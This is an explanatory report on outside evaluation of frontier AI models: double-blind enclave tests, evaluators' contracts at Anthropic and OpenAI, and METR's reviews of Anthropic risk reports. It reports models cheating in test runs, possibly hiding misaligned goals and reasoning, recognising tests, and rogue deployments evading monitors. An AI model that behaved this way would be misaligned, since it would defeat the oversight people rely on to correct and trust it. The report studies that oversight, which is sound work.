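OpenMined tested this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation, even with everyone on the same call.

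The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture. Neither side had put real secrets into the enclave, so the trial did not reach its central goal, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller commercial models. AVERI used unreleased safety prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

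This trial still required considerable trust in Google. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against its users. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that verified the enclave. Some of its code was also proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran alongside their prompts. AVERI knew this and accepted it. An independent cloud provider and verifier would make the arrangement more convincing.

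The largest models will be harder to test this way, because they need many connected processors, and the timing of the traffic between them could leak information about the model. Enclaves also suit a fixed set of questions better than an open investigation, since both sides have to approve the code. For an internal model, the evaluator would also need evidence that the model in the enclave is the one employees use. Beers and Toner wrote that future systems could include checks against swapping in a different model.

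## Agreeing what evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator can have good access to an internal model but no right to publish what it finds. Its contract with the developer sets the terms for both access and publication, and developers long kept these contracts private. Outsiders learned much more about them in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with embedded evaluators, whose staff work on a developer's premises or systems. Some of those evaluators then published their terms.

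### From the September pledges to signed agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", roughly what an employee doing similar work would have. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

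In private, both companies wanted more control than these statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of the people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

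Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to remove confidential information before publication, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Less than a year earlier, however, OpenAI had written that it reviewed and approved outside testers' publications.

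Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic put METR in the highest of three tiers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in the lowest. It was also negotiating terms with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models).

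### What counts as confidential

Most limits on publication depend on how the contract defines confidential information. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which define the term broadly. One definition covers any information about OpenAI's business or technology that the evaluator obtains during the work, everything the evaluator produces, and the terms of the agreement. Another adds unreleased models and their outputs. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from different contracts, and a given evaluator may not have signed all of them.

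When the terms of an agreement are confidential, an evaluator can't tell readers what it agreed to. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a developer to leave an evaluation without the public finding out.

The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", which affects most testing before a launch. If an evaluator tests a checkpoint in July and OpenAI launches a later version in August, the July results remain confidential because OpenAI never released that checkpoint. The evaluator still needs written approval to publish them.

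Developers can reasonably argue that nobody can list in advance everything an outsider might see inside a company. If staff had to check every document against a list, they would probably share less. Evaluators want a short list because they can't plan a study without knowing which results they can report.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to the evaluators' position. Reuters reported that METR still may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, instead says Anthropic can ask METR to remove these kinds of information from its publications. Both accounts could be right, since people working inside a company may come across material they were not supposed to see.

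One of OpenAI's excerpts ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. At the recent pace on Epoch's index, the best models would gain 28 to 30 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 mini and the best model in Epoch's comparison. A two-year-old finding would therefore be of little use for judging current risks.

The same excerpt allows an evaluator to disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets the developer take part in the proceeding. An evaluator could therefore answer a subpoena like the one California served on OpenAI. But under this wording, it could not volunteer a worrying finding to a regulator, and the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 do not cover contractors.

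The contract should also protect evaluators' own secrets, such as their test questions. Bucknall and colleagues argued that existing methods protect these especially poorly. OpenAI's definition excludes information that an evaluator can show it already had, so evaluators should keep dated copies of the tests they bring. OpenAI also offers zero data retention "where needed", which should stop it from storing evaluators' questions.

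In return, a developer can reasonably ask how an evaluator protects the information it receives. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The system covers METR's access to unreleased models, its relationships with AI companies, and its funding. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

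### Approval, redaction and notice

An approval right lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing a report. If the developer has only a redaction right, it can remove specific information, but the evaluator can publish the rest.

Developers have a serious argument for requiring their approval of evaluators' reports. A reader can combine two details that are harmless on their own to work out a secret, and a list of forbidden topics may not prevent this. Anthropic said it wanted approval over new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. Evaluators object that a company could use the same right to block an accurate report because it is embarrassing. Even if it never does, evaluators may soften their findings to make sure they can publish them.

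For factual accuracy, the contract can let the developer point out errors and explain misunderstandings but leave the evaluator to decide what to change. OpenAI says it approves publications to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy, but only confidentiality requires the power to remove text.

Redaction can still weaken a report considerably. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo found that a training method rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, the details of the method would be the best evidence, but they might also be a trade secret. Apollo could publish the conclusion without the details, but readers would have to take the conclusion on trust.

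Evaluators want the right to explain publicly what a developer showed them, refused them and redacted. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported that Apollo considers this right essential to its agreement. Developers may object that describing a redaction can reveal what it hides. Anthropic's terms deal with this by letting METR say what kind of information it removed and whether it agrees with the removal, without revealing the information.

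Developers also need to see a report before publication so that they can check it for secrets and fix any security flaws it describes. OpenAI has a right to see Transluce's report in advance, but Transluce's public summary of the terms does not specify how far in advance. Without a deadline, even a developer with no power to reject a report could delay it until it no longer mattered. Evaluators should therefore ask for a fixed review period, after which they can publish with any agreed redactions. METR included timely publication among the conditions it proposed to developers in October.

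### Staff, payment and disputes

A developer's right to approve an evaluator's staff can also affect the findings. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce embeds, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Such checks are reasonable, but a developer that could reject anyone for any reason could keep out its toughest critics. A good contract would limit rejections to listed grounds, require a reason for each, and let the evaluator publish how many people the developer rejected.

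Developers also worry about where else evaluators work. Reuters reported that they discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Applying this to whole organisations would limit the experience that makes evaluators useful, and few organisations can do the work. METR signed with both Anthropic and OpenAI within five weeks, so the agreements seem not to include a ban that broad. A ban on individuals would do much less harm because METR could send a different team to each company.

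A cooling-off period would go further by making people wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer. It would help protect developers from evaluators who might take their secrets to a competitor, and the public from evaluators who might write lenient reports in the hope of a job. The wait would disadvantage evaluators' staff, since the best-paid jobs in their field are at the companies they examine. None of the published accounts of the 2026 agreements mentions a cooling-off period.

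OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models, because it wants evaluation to be well funded and sustainable. It says payment never depends on the results. METR accepts free access and tokens (use of the models) but no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. An evaluator that accepts even a guaranteed fee has a reason to please the company, because it may want to be hired again. Developer funding for a benchmark creates a similar problem.

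Evaluators that refuse fees depend on donors. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, but few evaluators can expect that much. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, started through the Frontier Model Forum, so that no evaluator would depend on the company it was assessing. Someone outside the industry would need to decide who gets the money, to keep the companies from jointly choosing lenient evaluators.

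The contract also has to say who settles disagreements. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can go directly to the committee. This is probably quick and keeps secrets inside the company, but nobody outside OpenAI or its foundation reviews the dispute. At Anthropic, METR can dispute a redaction in public, which puts some pressure on the company but does not restore the text. An outside arbitrator bound by the same confidentiality rules could protect secrets and decide independently of the company, but no published account of the agreements mentions one.

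### The agreements compared

Two evaluators at the same company may have very different rights.

| Agreement | Access | Control over publication | Disclosure of conditions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's practice, November 2025 | Usually models intended for release; more where needed | OpenAI approves in writing | Needs consent if the contract's terms are confidential | Offered, but never dependent on results |
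| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow reviews; SecureBio has one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic approves | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | Evaluator, subject to redactions | Can dispute redactions publicly | Not reported |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Can describe and dispute redactions | METR says it accepts none |
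| OpenAI and Apollo | Agreed claims, models and periods, for four months | Apollo, subject to redactions and a rule on staff statements | Yes | Not reported |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not reported | Not reported | METR says it accepts none |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests and documents, for six weeks | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on internal-only results | Yes | None, but OpenAI covers computing |
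| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to models and systems, including training runs | Goodfire will publish findings; other terms not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The main change between 2025 and 2026 was that at least the most established evaluators no longer needed a developer's approval to publish, though the developer could still redact parts of their reports. Less established evaluators may still need permission. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after its current review.

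### Transluce and internal-only models

Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have six weeks of access from early December 2026 to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. They will be able to read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's safety case documents.

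However, the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Suppose OpenAI's tests reliably catch deception in a released model but miss it in a more capable internal one. Transluce could publish only the result for the released model. Readers might then conclude that the tests work, without knowing that they failed on the more capable model, where failure matters more.

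Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Such a statement would tell readers that something was missing, but not whether it was good or bad news. Readers should therefore treat the report as evidence about released models only, even if it contains no such statement.

OpenAI has a reasonable commercial case for the ban. Competitors could learn from a detailed result how capable its next model is before the company has decided whether to sell it, and a published weakness could help attackers. But these reasons apply much less to a general statement, such as whether Transluce's conclusions about the tests also hold for the internal model. Allowing one such sentence would make the public report far more useful.

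The length of the ban also matters. The definition in OpenAI's earlier contracts depends on whether a model is public on the proposed publication date, so an evaluator could sometimes wait for the launch and then publish. Transluce has not said whether its agreement works this way. Waiting would not help with a model that OpenAI shelved, as it did GPT-6.1 Astra, or with a checkpoint that differed from the version on sale.

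The complete, unredacted findings will go to the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent. This makes it harder for managers to hide a bad result. But Transluce's summary mentions no duty for the committee to publish the findings, respond to them or report them to a regulator. The arrangement helps OpenAI's board oversee the company, but outsiders have to trust the board to act.

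### Apollo and what employees say

Six Apollo researchers will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would catch them. They plan to publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and the detection of such behaviour. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

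For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for two weeks while staff used an internal model. Apollo can report the gap if it can find it in the monitoring records. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the gap, the public learns about it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it could not get an attestation and that its conclusions about internal use are weaker as a result, but it can't report what the engineer said.

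This clause has some merit, because employees can be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and they may speak more freely if they don't expect to see their remarks in print. A formal attestation is worth more to readers than an employee's remark, because the company is responsible for it. Under SB 53, a false attestation about catastrophic risk could also have legal consequences.

The weakness is that Apollo can establish independently only what its access allows. OpenAI can withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible or a security risk, or to protect intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. If the monitor was off outside the agreed period, Apollo might not have the records, and OpenAI would control the only other way to publish the engineer's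 account.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint might well stay silent. Three safety researchers said the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. The company had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration.

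OpenAI told the US public broadcaster NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. To make that process more credible, the contract could set a deadline for each statement, require OpenAI to give reasons for refusing one, and send disputed statements to the board committee. METR's October proposal included private staff interviews, which would help with the reluctance to speak but not with the limits on publication.

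### The signed terms and the September pledges

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and it encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic has so far publicly given terms this strong only to METR. SecureBio has neither employee-level access nor the right to publish without permission.

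OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Without access to Slack, evaluators may not know which problems employees are discussing or whom to ask about them.

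Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. thezvi added that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

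OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had the final say on much of the work and could set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

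Narrow assignments can still produce useful evidence. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can choose what to prioritise within that run, subject to the agreed access. Few outsiders have been able to study a run like this. OpenAI says these initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, where the public knows least.

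OpenAI says in its defence that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and help establish best practices. It is right that the industry has no agreed standard, and a short pilot is a sensible way to find out which rules work. But Altman's promise did not depend on a standard, and by 16 November OpenAI could have used Anthropic's agreement with METR as a model. OpenAI instead cited the White House accord, which is much less specific about access than Altman had been.

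### The evaluators' letter and AEF-1

Evaluators published their own conditions before either company announced its terms. The open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. By mid-October it had more than 200, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or offer rewards that depend on their findings. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Evaluators should also be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. According to Reuters, the letter also calls for protection from retaliation.

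METR's agreement with Anthropic meets most of these conditions, as far as the public can tell. SecureBio's does not, because Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Apollo and Transluce can write their own conclusions and explain their conditions, but the limits on staff statements and internal-only models are hard to reconcile with "full" editorial control. OpenAI's contracts from 2025 met the condition on payment but not the one on editorial control. Any contract that made its own terms confidential also failed the condition on openness.

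OpenAI meets the request for several evaluators, though it is unclear whether they can compare their findings. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. According to ITPro, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to debug and align models. thezvi thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Faculty's independence from Anthropic depends partly on how much other business its owner, Accenture, does with Anthropic.

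The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, reports will be easier to compare, and an evaluator that leaves out a condition will have to explain why.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 3 December 2026) argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are too weak. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman also finds the standard lenient about family and friends, and says that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

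His invented example is a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The sister, who still works at the company, offers him a job during the evaluation. Each of these ties is possible in a small field where people move between evaluators and developers, though the case is exaggerated and is not evidence that any real evaluator has changed its findings. A longer disclosure form and a cooling-off period would easily cover most of these ties.

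The hope of future access is harder to deal with, and Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address it. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, stood by the findings in their report about the Hugging Face attack. But they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

Transluce will face similar pressure. Its pilot should end around mid-January 2027, and it intends to begin a longer assessment with broader access early that year. Transluce and OpenAI have not finalised the details of that assessment, so Transluce may be writing about OpenAI's tests while OpenAI decides how much to show it next. OpenAI could remove much of this pressure by committing to the terms of the longer assessment before it sees the pilot's findings.

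## Reviewing a developer's unredacted risk report

An outside evaluator can assess a developer's safety case without testing the model. The developer writes a report arguing that its models pose little risk, and the evaluator reads the full text, including the passages the developer plans to redact, along with supporting evidence. The evaluator then publishes a judgment on both the argument and the redactions. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports this way three times between August 2025 and May 2026, before Anthropic gave it employee-level access.

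The steps were similar each time. Anthropic shared internal material with a small METR team, which discussed it with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. METR sent its objections, and Anthropic revised the report or was expected to. Anthropic also checked METR's review for confidential information before publication. This kind of review takes less work than an independent assessment, but the developer chooses which argument to make and supplies most of the evidence for it.

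### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It based this conclusion on three claims about Claude Opus 4: that the model was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The report used these claims to argue that nine kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models, were improbable.

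METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic supplied: the unredacted report, an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early Opus 4 checkpoint.

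METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. For example, it asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and whether METR had been able to get results as good as the company's own. METR can't publish the answers. To check them, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It completed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak evidence that so many answers are accurate.

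The follow-up questions were more productive. One was about training pressure that could teach a model to hide bad intentions from its chain of thought. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who had read only the draft would have had no reason to doubt the original statement.

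METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be able to act on misaligned goals without writing down its reasoning about them, and might recognise a test without saying so. METR thought this unlikely and did not expect it to create a significant sabotage risk, because the model's capabilities were limited. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published review listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new.

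### Judging a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria. The most instructive case is Anthropic's estimate of how much effective compute increased between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computing, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold. Anthropic used its estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

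| Criterion | Question | METR's view of the effective-compute redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | A technical estimate, with the gap marked where it occurs |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons sound? | Yes, the estimate is commercially sensitive |
| Balance | Does the redaction weigh the company's interests fairly against the public's? | Yes |
| Materiality | Does the missing text affect the reviewer's assessment? | Yes, it supported a claim that METR accepted |

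The reason is commercial. In the invented example, a competitor that could guess from chip purchases that computing had risen fourfold would need only the twelvefold total to work out that the algorithms had become three times as efficient.

At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public note that it had shared the estimate. Readers know that the figure exists and that METR considered it important, but not how large it is. Anthropic explained parts of its method, but METR could not verify the figure. The redaction does well on all four criteria, but these cover only whether a company had good reason to remove something, so the estimate itself could still be wrong.

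A later redaction looks harder to defend. For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web reported that the model finished its review in 24 minutes and objected to the full redaction of an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment. The model argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and Anthropic called the criticism fair.

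A review by the company's own model is a poor substitute for an outsider's, a limitation noted in the model's review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promises in the third version of the policy only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. thezvi thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

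### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

On 11 February 2026, six days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version of the report.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found that the public lost little from the redactions. Four of the five redacted passages were labelled "intellectual property protection", though one of those was only commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security" instead of just "public safety". It also thought Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside.

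METR had two major disagreements with the argument. First, it doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because Opus 4.6 could probably recognise artificial test scenarios and METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring the models' time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though its methods for detecting cheating were not identical. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR said it was "uncertain" whether the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

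METR also objected that the report gave little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch new and worrying abilities.

Anthropic's system card reported results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, Anthropic said that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 would probably do worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage work unnoticed, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. METR published Anthropic's correction in its review.

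Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. In its second review, METR removed two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that the first version traced misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, although METR thought it could also arise in pretraining. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's standard training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but its two major disagreements remained.

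METR recommends that readers use the first review, because it evaluates the report as METR originally received it. This is good advice for readers judging how well Anthropic assesses its own risks. The second review evaluates an argument that METR had already helped to fix, so it is more useful for assessing Opus 4.6 itself.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review. It used its editorial control only to have METR reword the description of one minor issue, which revealed too much about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the work that it was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review had appeared.

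### A chapter with nothing blacked out

METR's third review covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI might cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and that the risk was therefore very low in every field of research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

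From 6 March, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of follow-up conversations with participants, some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress, and an internal review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one. If every participant had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

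The wording may also have influenced the answers. In the survey's introduction, Anthropic called the survey one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table containing the key question included the phrase "that we don't expect to see" about the abilities it listed. Five participants initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its previous review, METR had worried that this follow-up had put pressure on them. After seeing summaries of the conversations, METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

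METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still accelerate enormously if people chose the research direction while AI systems ran every experiment and wrote all the code. Anthropic also had not given an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and saying that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements. On that assumption, METR removed one significant and one minor issue in its updated review. The corrections would make the report more accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence.

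This section of the risk report had no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that readers could not see. A redaction marks text that a developer wrote and then removed, so there is nothing to mark if the report summarises a survey in one sentence and never includes the questions. Readers could not have known that the lowest answer was "below 50%" or that one person had not answered. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the underlying material, so its opinion on redactions doesn't cover the most important omission. A reviewer can address this by listing each piece of unpublished evidence that a conclusion depends on, whether or not it was redacted.

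### SecureBio and the weapons chapter

METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, a field where it says it lacks expertise. SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which METR does not need under its current agreement.

A favourable verdict from SecureBio is weaker evidence than the same verdict from a reviewer that needs no approval, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Published criticism is more convincing. METR published serious objections in 2026 while Anthropic had a veto, so the company does not always block criticism.

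A specialist who checks only the written argument could miss a lot, as Anthropic's mistake in February shows. The company's risk report that month did not account for the human feedback platforms, where its bioweapon classifiers were off. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the February risk from very low to low.

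A reviewer could have judged every argument in the February chapter sound and still missed this. To catch it, they would have needed a list of who had access to the models and which safeguards applied to each group. SecureBio or any later reviewer should ask for such a list before assessing how well the safeguards work.

### What documents cannot settle

Reviewers who see the full report and its supporting records can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether the summaries are accurate, and whether the redactions are labeled honestly. They need to run direct tests to find out what a model can do or whether a safeguard works.

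Anthropic's search for misuse on the feedback platforms illustrates the difference. The company's model Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human message from the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web reported that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams and that all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

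A reviewer with access to these records could confirm the counts and read the same transcripts, but that would not show how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 had failed to flag. To measure that, the reviewer would have to plant known examples among ordinary transcripts and count how many the model flagged. METR similarly suggested in 2025 that Anthropic test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave or on incidents that people had already identified.

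METR's agreement with Anthropic also depended on evidence from outside the reports. METR said it would have been less confident about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. On automated research, it said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

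No such public record exists for a model that stays inside the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A document review of an internal model therefore needs to be stricter than METR's reviews of Opus 4.6, or be accompanied by direct testing. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

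## Testing the internal models of four companies

On 19 May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, based on tests of models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR assessed both the models and how each company used and monitored AI, and did not tie the work to any product launch. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents would need means (the ability to do harm), motive (a reason to try) and opportunity (safeguards weak enough to let the attempt succeed).

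### From contracts to publication

METR had planned the work since the previous autumn. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped structure the project and negotiate the agreements with the companies.

The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was making progress.

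METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication, it sent them a draft as a courtesy. The companies had no right to approve the draft, but METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. The finished report was more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy.

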